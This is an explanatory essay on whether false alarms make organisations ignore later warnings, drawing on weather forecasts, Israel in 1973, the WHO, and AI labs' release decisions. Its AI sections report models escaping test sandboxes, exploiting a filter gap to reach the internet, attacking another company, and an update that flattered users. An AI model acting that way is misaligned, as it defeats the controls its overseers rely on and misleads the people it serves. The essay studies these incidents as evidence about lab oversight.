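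People can also blame the cry wolf effect too quickly. In October 2018, flash floods killed 15 people in the Aude region of France after many residents dismissed an orange alert, the second-highest level. An interior ministry spokesman said that forecasters used orange so often that people no longer took it into account. But *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) reports that the region had had only three earlier orange alerts for rain and flooding that year. The last came a few days before the disaster, with rain that soaked the ground and probably made the floods worse.

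### How advisers win and lose a reputation

Unlike sirens and computer programs, human advisers have careers as well as track records. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger ran four experiments on how people judge advisers. They measured how much weight people gave to advice and, in the last experiment, how much people would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed a view of an adviser quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

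The first of these findings makes a cry wolf effect harder to detect in an AI lab. If executives give their own opinions extra weight, they will underrate warnings even from a researcher who has never been wrong. The other findings suggest that one conspicuous mistake could damage her credibility more than one success would improve it. However, the experiments studied advice in general, not warnings about rare events.

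The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that trust is fragile in the same way. In Adam's summary, trust builds slowly and can vanish at once, partly because bad events are easier to notice than good ones. This argument may apply more to misses than to false alarms. People tend to remember a flood that forecasters missed and forget a day on which nothing happened, unless they paid a lot to prepare for it.

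Early mistakes may be especially damaging. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which Joslyn and LeClerc gave people forecasts with large errors at first and better ones later. The better forecasts did not restore the trust lost through the early errors. A safety team's first few warnings could therefore shape its reputation for years, although the experiment tested trust in weather forecasts, not in colleagues.

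### From the weather to a release decision

Executives at a lab hear far fewer warnings than the students in these experiments did. Bolton and Katok's figures suggest that a few errors make people only somewhat less likely to heed warnings. A listener who would have heeded 80% of warnings without probabilities would still heed about 73% after four errors, and about 76% if the warnings had included probabilities. But people sometimes give up much faster. In one of LeClerc's earlier versions of the salting task, students abandoned the program's advice after only three nights on average.

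Feedback in AI labs is also slower and less clear. The students learned within moments whether the road had frozen, while a lab may wait years to learn whether criminals have used its model, and may never find out. The delay should protect safety staff somewhat, because people can't count a warning as a false alarm until it seems to have been wrong. But it also makes people rely more on their impressions. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, people who trusted their local forecasters thought that false alarms were rarer, whatever the county's record. Executives who already distrust a safety team could likewise remember more of its warnings as mistakes.

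The most important difference may be how much people give up by responding. Sheltering from a tornado takes up part of a family's evening, and the all-clear comes as a relief. Delaying a model can cost a company a month's sales, and its staff see no sign that a danger has passed. Bolton and Katok found that past errors had a somewhat stronger effect when protection cost 75 tokens than when it cost 25. The comparison isn't clean, because students in the 25-token version were learning to ignore reassurance rather than warnings, but it suggests that the cry wolf effect is larger where precautions are expensive.

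On the other hand, executives know the person who is warning them, so they can ask what she saw and learn that a false alarm had a sensible cause. If she reports that a model broke into a test network, an engineer can repeat the test, much as a controller can check an alert against the radar. If she predicts what criminals will do with the model, her listeners are more like the people of Carnation, who had to decide whether to believe a siren about a dam they couldn't see. Colleagues who know her may also suspect her motives, which people don't do with a program that recommends salting roads.

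Every adviser in the salting and token games kept giving forecasts, however often people ignored them. A researcher who has lost standing may not speak up next time, just as participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies were reluctant to speak up about unlikely dangers. Executives would then never hear the warning, and experiments that measure only how listeners respond would show no effect.

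## Has this happened in other organisations that rely on experts?

Israel's military intelligence and the World Health Organization (WHO) each responded late to a real danger after an earlier warning had seemed to be a false alarm. Both resemble an AI lab more than a town with a warning siren does, because their specialists worked with the leaders they advised. Some writers blame the earlier alarm for the delay. The evidence for this is fairly good in the Israeli case and thin in the WHO's, and other causes clearly mattered in both.

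### The attack that didn't come in May

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was planning to attack in mid-May to win back the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost in 1967. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, warned of war. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and army chief of staff David Elazar began to prepare for it under an alert called Blue-White. Eli Zeira, who had taken over military intelligence the previous October, doubted that Egypt would attack, and no attack came in May.

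The alert lasted for several months, according to the Israeli journalist Ron Ben-Yishai in *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory*. During that time, reservists trained intensively and the army formed new armoured units and stocked up on ammunition and spare parts. Ben-Yishai credits these preparations with getting reserve units to the front within hours instead of days when war did come. He gives no figure for the cost, but preparations on this scale must have been expensive. He also writes that Zeira and his branch became much more influential after the alert, because they had apparently been right.

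They had also been lucky. Ben-Yishai writes that Egypt and Syria did intend to attack in May, but Syria's president backed out at the last minute because he wanted more Soviet tanks, and the two countries put off the attack until October. The Mossad's warning was therefore right about the plan, although no war followed in May. Israelis learned this only after the October war.

That autumn Egypt and Syria massed forces along the front lines on a scale that the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), called unprecedented. On 3 October Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, who ran the research branch under Zeira, told a meeting with the prime minister, Golda Meir, that war did not seem likely. Nobody disagreed, according to *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, an English version of the commission's partial report. By 5 October five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria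 thought war was certain or highly likely, but the branch's summary still gave it a "low probability", and the leaders who read the branch's reports didn't know what the analysts thought. Dayan later told the commission that he "never once heard an estimate that disputed" Zeira's, according to testimony published in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

At about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October, the holy day of Yom Kippur, Zeira reported that war would begin at six that evening. It began at about two in the afternoon, before Israel could call up its reserves in an orderly way.

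### Did the quiet May lead to the surprise in October?

Zeira, the intelligence chief, had correctly doubted in May that war was coming. Ben-Yishai thinks this success was part of the reason Meir, Dayan and Elazar set aside their own worries when Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, warned them on the eve of Yom Kippur. Dayan and Elazar had prepared for war in May despite Zeira's doubts, but they deferred to him in October, when his views were much the same. His success in May is an obvious possible explanation for the change, which supports Ben-Yishai's view.

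The Agranat Commission, however, gave three other reasons for the intelligence failure. Zeira's branch clung to "the conception", a theory that Egypt would not start a war until it had the air power to attack Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Zeira had also promised the army enough notice to call up its reserves, and the army built its plans on that promise. Finally, his analysts explained away the build-up as a defensive move by Syria and an exercise by Egypt, which had held similar exercises before.

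The commission found that this way of thinking was already established when Zeira took over, so the alarm in May can't have created it, though it may have strengthened it. The commission didn't mention the alarm in these conclusions, but that doesn't settle whether the alarm had an effect. The conclusions come from the first of its three reports, and it gave its reasons in the second, according to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*.

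Other accounts also give the spring alarm little weight. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) mentions an army investigation that found Egypt and Syria had planted false information about how much they feared Israel. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) describes Israel's faith in its air force, whose commander assured Elazar on 19 April that his planes could hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. He said this before the feared date in May had passed, so the false alarm could not have caused his confidence. Ben-Yishai himself adds that Israel's leaders feared how the United States would react.

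Elazar, at least, was still worried. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how he put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front line. But he had not recommended mobilising some of the reserves at the start of that week, a more expensive precaution that the Agranat Commission concluded he should have taken. Because May had passed quietly, he may have been reluctant to ask for costly preparations a second time, but that is an inference.

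### The villager who said there was no wolf

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, nobody argues with the boy. Suppose one villager had insisted each time that there was no wolf. After two false alarms, the villager would have gained credibility and the boy would have lost it. At the third alarm, the others would have stayed at home partly because they distrusted the boy and partly because they trusted the villager who had been right twice.

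The sceptic deserves some of that trust. Suppose Zeira had put the chance of war in May at 10% and Zamir had put it at 50% (both figures are invented). After May passed without war, a leader who had trusted them equally should have been 64% confident in Zeira. If both men gave the same figures in October, the leader should have put the chance of war at about 24%. Calling up the reserves would then have made sense if, in a war, it would prevent losses of a little over four times its cost. A leader who adopted the view of whoever had been right in May would have used 10%, and would have called up the reserves only if the losses prevented were more than ten times the cost.

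Sceptics can also build a good record with little effort. In the earlier example of five increasingly dangerous models, someone who declared every model safe without testing any of them would have an 83% chance of a perfect record just before the most dangerous release. Outcome bias would make that record look even better.

Zeira was right that there would be no war in May, but his reasoning may have been wrong. He had adopted the theory that Egypt would not fight without more air power. If the attack did not go ahead because Syria wanted more tanks, the quiet month was not evidence for his theory, but nobody in Israel could have known that at the time.

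The Agranat Commission found that by October Zeira's superiors thought highly of him and that he was ready to act as "final arbiter" on intelligence. Ben-Yishai traces this authority to Zeira's success in May, but the commission did not. The war then destroyed Zeira's standing. The commission said that he could not stay in his post, and it recommended removing Elazar too, although Elazar had taken the warning in May seriously.

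### The swine flu pandemic

The WHO declared H1N1 swine flu a pandemic on 11 June 2009, but the disease turned out to be milder than many experts had feared. A year later the British MP Paul Flynn, who had investigated the declaration for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, called the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech's *WHO may have overrated H1N1 pandemic*. In its resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the assembly accused the WHO of vastly overestimating the danger and complained that health authorities had wasted large sums of public money. It also feared that people would lose confidence in public health advice, which could "prove disastrous" in a worse pandemic. The resolution passed by 60 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review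 Advances* (2010).

An independent committee answered the critics in the World Health Organization's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). It argued that people could fairly judge the WHO only on what was known at the time, and the early evidence had been alarming. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, which turned out to be about five times too high. The committee found no evidence that drug companies had influenced the WHO. The WHO also hadn't rushed to declare a pandemic. It waited until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions.

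The pandemic did cause harm. CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, an article about the committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, gives estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths. This is similar to a fairly mild flu season, but the virus hit children and young adults unusually hard.

The WHO was partly to blame for the charge of exaggeration. Its official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a disease had spread, but one of its online documents described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". When staff changed such documents without explanation, critics suspected that the WHO had quietly changed the definition. It also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, and several of them had declared possible conflicts of interest. As with GPT-2, many people remembered a stronger warning than the organisation had meant to give.

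### Why the WHO was slow to declare an Ebola emergency

On 23 March 2014, the WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea. It waited until 8 August to declare an international emergency, which is a call for help from the rest of the world. By then nearly 1,000 people had died, and the death toll passed 10,000 within a year of the first announcement.

*Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015), an Associated Press investigation, traced the delay through internal documents. In mid-April, an Ebola expert in the WHO's Africa office wrote that his colleagues were seeing only "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for experienced staff. On 4 June, a scientist told headquarters that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, who headed the department for epidemic diseases, replied that this wouldn't help control the outbreak and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June, she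 and her colleagues told the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". Officials also worried about disrupting the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. None of the messages quoted in *Emails* mentions the criticism over swine flu.

The best evidence that the criticism mattered comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an official review whose members met senior WHO staff. The panel listed the criticism as one of many causes of the WHO's delay. Others included poor data, fear of damaging the countries' economies and reluctance to challenge governments. The panel cited no document or witness for the effect of the criticism and didn't say how large it was. Two months earlier, according to DW, the panel had said it was "still unclear" why the WHO had taken so long.

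*Leader of WHO parries critics* (2015), a *New York Times* article published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that some of Chan's critics and supporters wondered whether swine flu had made her "gun-shy", and that she said it had not. In 2004 Hong Kong's legislature had also censured her for not pressing China hard enough over SARS when she was a health official in the city. If past criticism shaped her decisions, it could have made her either slower or quicker to raise an alarm.

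Scholars have since repeated the swine flu explanation with varying confidence. *WHO is responsible for the failure on Ebola?* suggests that the criticism "may be" one reason for the delay, while *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* states that the overreaction of 2009 hastened the WHO's move to a more passive role. Repeating the explanation adds little evidence for it without new documents or testimony from people who took part in the decision.

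However, the WHO declared polio an international emergency in May 2014, three months before Ebola, so fear of criticism can't have stopped its leaders from declaring emergencies altogether. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, argues that Ebola's reputation explains the difference. About two dozen earlier outbreaks had killed some 1,500 people in total, and most experts believed that outbreaks ended on their own. Reported cases fell in April and May, and several aid organisations sent their staff elsewhere. The fall was probably misleading, partly because people who distrusted foreign health workers avoided the treatment centres.

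As in Israel, a quiet spell made the people who had played down the danger look right. A WHO representative in the region assured colleagues that the virus would soon subside, as it had in earlier outbreaks. But some of those outbreaks had ended because people worked to end them. *The World Health Organization Comes Under Fire for Failure to Stop Ebola* (Walt, 2014) describes a WHO campaign that stopped one in Congo in 1995 after 254 deaths. Anyone who concluded from such an outbreak that Ebola subsides on its own was mistaking the doctors' success for evidence that the optimists were right.

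Swine flu may also have affected the response to Ebola through the WHO's rules. Honigsbaum writes that the WHO set up a system for grading emergencies after what he calls the "false alarm" of 2009. In April 2014 officials used it to place Ebola in grade 2, which meant "moderate public health consequences" and allowed them to send more help without alarming Guinea's trading partners. He thinks systems of this kind marginalised Ebola just as it was crossing borders. If he is right, a false alarm can influence later decisions even when nobody's personal standing has changed.

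Lack of money slowed the response too. Walt reports that the WHO laid off 1,000 people in 2010 and later halved its budget for responding to outbreaks, after the financial crisis had cut its funding.

### Which links have evidence behind them

In both cases, the evidence is weakest for the last step, from the earlier episode to the delay.

| Step | Israel, 1973 | WHO, 2009 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
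| Specialists gave an early warning | Documented | Documented |
| The warning proved mistaken | Disputed: no war came in May, but Ben-Yishai says the enemy had only postponed it | Disputed: the pandemic was real but milder than feared |
| The people who gave it lost standing | Inferred | Documented: European parliamentarians condemned the WHO |
| The people who dismissed it gained standing | Inferred by Ben-Yishai from Zeira's success in May | Inferred |
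| Leaders responded late to the next danger | Documented | Documented |
| The earlier episode contributed to the delay | Disputed | Disputed: the Ebola panel lists it and Chan denies it |

### How an AI company differs

Both cases are well known because they ended badly, so they can't show how often false alarms do this kind of damage. Few people would write about an organisation that raised a false alarm and then handled the next danger properly. The WHO's declaration on polio came after the same criticism over swine flu, but it gets far less attention than the delay over Ebola.

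The relationships in these cases also differed from those in a lab. The WHO's critics in 2010 were mostly outsiders, and their criticism supposedly made its leaders afraid to warn the world. Safety staff usually warn their own executives in private, so a parliament is unlikely to condemn them for it. Israel's leaders were choosing between two intelligence agencies, and Zeira was a specialist himself. His closest equivalent in a lab would be a respected engineer who disagrees with the safety team, not an executive who knows little about the model.

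Israel's first warning also came with a date, so everyone could see when that date had passed. Safety staff seldom give a date for the misuse they fear, which makes it harder for a sceptic to show that they were wrong. Israeli analysts also had to work out the intentions of governments that were deceiving them, whereas a lab can at least test its model's abilities.

Perhaps the largest difference is commercial. Israel's army and the WHO exist to prevent the kinds of harm they failed to stop, and neither made money by waiting. An AI company earns money by releasing models, so its executives may prefer the sceptic's advice before anyone has a track record. A few releases without incident would then give them a respectable reason to take that advice.

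## Do AI labs now discount warnings because of earlier ones?

No public record shows an AI lab rejecting a safety warning because an earlier one had not come true. The closest evidence is a March 2025 document in which OpenAI looked back on GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, took this as a sign that anyone with a concern would now need far more proof. Labs keep most of their internal arguments private, so the lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. But enough is known about several decisions to look for signs of it.

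### How lost standing could change a decision

An executive who thinks less of the safety team may ask it for more proof. In a hypothetical case where a $20 million delay would prevent a $1 billion attack, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%. An executive who won't approve the delay unless an attack looks more likely than not has raised that threshold to 50%, and would accept an expected loss of up to $500 million to avoid spending $20 million.

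An executive can also answer a warning by pointing out that the last model was fine. This doesn't require criticising anyone, so people may say it in meetings where they would never accuse a colleague of raising false alarms. It is sometimes a good argument, but it fails when each model is more dangerous than the last, because the earlier models would probably have clean records even if the next one were to cause serious harm.

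Managers who expect the safety team to object may consult it late. If the company has already announced a launch date and promised the model to customers, a month's delay might cost $60 million instead of $20 million. The probability of harm needed to justify that delay then rises from 2% to 6%, so a warning of a 5% chance of harm, which would have justified waiting before the announcement, no longer does. The executive who rejects the warning may be weighing it correctly, but the mistake was setting the launch date before consulting the safety team.

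Staff who expect their concerns to be dismissed may not report a risk they put at 5%, and executives may take their silence as reassurance. Others may resign. Suppose six of a lab's ten reviewers put the risk from a new model at 1% and the other four put it at 10%. Their average is 4.6%, enough to justify a delay. If the four worried reviewers leave, the average falls to 1% without anyone changing their estimate, and the lab goes ahead.

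Even in a lab where no warning has ever proved false, busy managers may consult safety staff late, and researchers may leave for better offers.

### The argument over "outsized caution"

*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes a change in how OpenAI expects the world to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. If that were right, today's systems would teach developers little about AGI, and the best they could do would be to practise by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. In the 2025 document, it expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe, and on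 this view releasing models helps safety.

Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. He wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which it now calls iterative deployment. He praised most of the document but thought this passage treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without such evidence, the company would "just keep shipping", which he called a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

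Brundage is right that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps. His claim about motives is harder to accept in full, because a senior employee whom Toby Shevlane called Cameron described the delay partly as practice for later, more powerful models, which fits OpenAI's 2025 account better than Brundage allows. But people can sensibly practise for a danger that arrives gradually, so Cameron's remark doesn't show that he expected a leap.

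OpenAI seems to have edited the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The later version uses "outsized" and "initially didn't release" instead. The new wording is less critical of the people who urged caution and indicates that OpenAI later released the model.

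Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, admits that the fears about GPT-2 look silly now, but he puts that down to hindsight. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to let everyone download the full model at once, when nobody knew what would happen. He thinks the model did roughly no harm, and that releasing it in stages let OpenAI find that out while it could still stop. He worries about a company that remembers only that it "looked silly". He argues that if AI is improving exponentially, a lab that waits to see serious effects before acting will always act too late.

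OpenAI has a reasonable case. If progress is gradual, a lab that watches millions of people use one model will learn things about the next that theory alone would not reveal. Mowshowitz himself agreed that releasing models was, on balance, helpful at the time he wrote. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and it did not say that staff must prove a danger first. It called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and said that it might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or release only tools developed with the model's help. Someone who applied the whole document would have good grounds for taking an early warning seriously.

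Much of the disagreement is over how often a new model differs sharply from the one before. Suppose the current model has behaved well, and the lab concludes that a similar successor would have a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, while a model with very different abilities would have a 20% chance. If there is a 5% chance that the next model will be very different, the overall risk is about 1.5%, too low to justify the month's delay in the earlier example. If that chance is 10%, the overall risk is about 2.5%, and the lab should wait, even though the current model has the same record of good behaviour.

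Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with small changes each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's changes would always be that small. He also said the company seemed to be offering possible justifications for future actions that might not meet its past safety standards. Mowshowitz listed five OpenAI releases after GPT-2, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, that felt to him like plausible sudden advances. If even two or three of them were sudden advances, a lab should not assume that its next model will resemble its last.

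The case of the model that broke out of its sandbox to post on GitHub partly supports each side. Staff discovered the model's failures by using it, as the 2025 document recommended, but OpenAI reported that its existing tests had missed them.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single author's view published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is harsher. It argues that if a company thinks its technology could kill everyone, the company, rather than its critics, should bear the burden of proof. This is persuasive for a danger on that scale, but it would be too strict as a rule for every release, since OpenAI could never have proved in 2019 that nobody would use GPT-2 for spam. How much proof to ask for, and from whom, should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A lab would be making the error Brundage feared if it applied the standard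 of evidence suitable for spam to a model that might help someone make a weapon.

In the 2025 document, OpenAI publicly said it had treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's apparent power called for. An employee could cite this to argue against a later warning, but there is no public evidence that anyone has. Brundage had left the company by then, so his reading of the passage isn't a firsthand account of how its executives treated warnings in 2025.

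### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot called Meena by January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, by 2021, but it didn't offer either to the public at the time. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public demonstration. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives turned them down several times and said at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men gave up and left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI.

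OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January, according to the New York Times, an internal Google presentation proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to speed up its fairness reviews. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March.

The newspaper reported in April that two of Google's reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Its sources said that Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed such products, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release it. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks to the document.

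On either account, the reviewers had little influence over the release. People attributed this to competition. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's top lawyer told research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard for a release. Nobody quoted in these reports said that the reviewers, or anyone before them, had raised a false alarm.

The most obvious candidate for an earlier false alarm at Google came in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing LaMDA for hate speech, announced that the program was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. Most AI researchers thought he was wrong. The episode could have made Google's executives more impatient with worried staff, but Google kept LaMDA under tight restrictions for the rest of that summer and autumn, and changed course only when a competitor's product became popular.

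ChatGPT may also have made Google's earlier caution look like a mistake. Google's leaders had held back a chatbot partly because they worried about its possible responses, and a rival then released one that was widely praised. Many people concluded that Google had worried too much, which makes this a perceived false alarm of a sort. The timing suggests that this perception mattered less than the competition did, because a few weeks were enough to show that ChatGPT was popular but not that it was safe.

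### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, seven weeks after the argument over GPT-2, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a statement on 2 May. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch, so it had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold the update back. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

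This looks like what Brundage warned about, because staff raised a vague concern and measurable good news outweighed it. But OpenAI didn't mention any earlier false alarm, and even an executive who trusted the testers completely might have released the update. "Slightly off" doesn't specify a probability or a particular harm. OpenAI's statement also suggests that the testers were worried mainly about the model's tone and had not clearly identified the flattery.

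These testers were judging the model's manner, and it is unclear how many of them counted as safety staff. But their case shows what happened after a warning came true. Within days, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the scores were good, which gave testers' impressions formal weight. If the update had pleased everyone, the same remarks would probably have left no trace, and nobody outside the company would know how often testers had said such things about models that turned out well.

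### The case for blaming competition

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. According to Nolan, about six people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the promised 20% of the company's computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who focused on long-term risks had left.

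These departures, like the four resignations in the invented example, could have left a more relaxed group to judge the next model. But Leike blamed the company's focus on products. He didn't say that executives had stopped believing his team because its predictions had failed, and few of its warnings could have failed by then, because the team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist. He was one party to a dispute, though, and leaders who had privately lost faith in such warnings might also have given his team too little computing power. His statement is therefore good evidence that he thought commercial goals were taking priority, but weaker evidence of the reason.

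If competition is the main reason labs become less cautious, their caution should drop when a rival launches a product, whatever their own safety staff have predicted. If false alarms are the main reason, caution should fade after several releases without incident, even when no rival is close. Google's sudden change after ChatGPT fits the competition explanation. OpenAI's conduct after GPT-2 doesn't fit the false-alarm explanation, since it kept GPT-3 behind an interface and still staged the release of CLIP after two years of ridicule.

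The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported this and linked it to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it would not make such a change lightly and would keep its own protections stricter than the rival's.

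Competition and past false alarms can also influence the same decision. An executive may want to release a model because a rival is about to, but defend the decision by saying that the last three models caused no trouble. The minutes of the meeting would include that argument and leave out the rival. A researcher who read them later would see a clear case of the cry wolf effect, even though the lab might have released the model without any earlier false alarms. Conversely, a lab that has lost patience with its safety team can say that competition forced it to release.

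### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026, which would be surprising if labs had learned to ignore their safety staff. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. It wrote that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay.

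The second pause followed an accident on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled which addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not get onto the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October.

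Both pauses followed something that had already gone wrong. They show that OpenAI's leaders would stop expensive work after an attack or an escape, which is easier than stopping because an analyst thinks one is likely. OpenAI had also promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a model with critical abilities until it had specified adequate protections, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In late May and June, before the attack, OpenAI had failed to act on signs that its models were getting out. That is the year's clearest example of a lab failing to act on a true warning, but the published accounts don't report that earlier false alarms had made anyone complacent.

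One of the August changes does affect the burden of proof. OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof Brundage feared in 2025, under which a company would keep going until someone proved the danger. But the rule covers only automated alerts about what a model is doing now, so it doesn't help a researcher who is worried about next year's model.

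The tone of the company's most senior scientist had also moved far from that of the 2025 document. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the next few years could bring jumps in ability at least as large as any so far, and that big training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them. He called for "extreme caution", thought that no lab understood its models well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Pachocki is one of the reviewers who can veto a training run under OpenAI's new guidelines. A safety researcher who brings him a concern may need little credibility of her own, because he already shares it.

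Anthropic took a different line at first. In August it argued that its protections prevented the sort of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to allow time to protect the model against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies had to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company was prepared to extend the delay.

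This is better evidence against the cry wolf effect than OpenAI's pauses, because Amodei said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. Executives who had learned to dismiss warnings would be unlikely to give up six weeks in a race where, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Some observers doubted how much Anthropic had given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is harder to explain as a normal part of the cycle. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace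 the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) welcomed the essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an international agreement.

The delay is also better evidence about Amodei than about the people who advise him. He has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, and he didn't say whether safety staff had asked for the six weeks or he had thought of it himself.

A more general problem with using 2026 as a test is that any cry wolf effect should have been at its weakest then. By August, models had attacked another company and escaped from their test environments, so several old warnings had come true in public. The years from 2020 to early 2025 would be a better test, since labs released one model after another without a catastrophe, but far less is known about what safety staff said then and how executives answered.

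### What employees said, and three dismissals

Some people inside the labs doubted that their leaders were listening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several employees of leading AI companies thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

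OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and mentioned its delayed pretraining. Mills's sources were anonymous and may not have been typical. They also disagreed. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An executive who rejects the advice to stop may be siding with other experts on the staff.

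The employees' complaint that executives are out of touch is close to what staff would say if there were a cry wolf effect, but these employees attributed the problem to money. The report doesn't mention any earlier warning that damaged their standing. Their fear was also mostly about decisions that the companies had not yet made.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October raises the question of whether people still feel free to speak. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. The company said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It alleged a breach of trust but gave few details.

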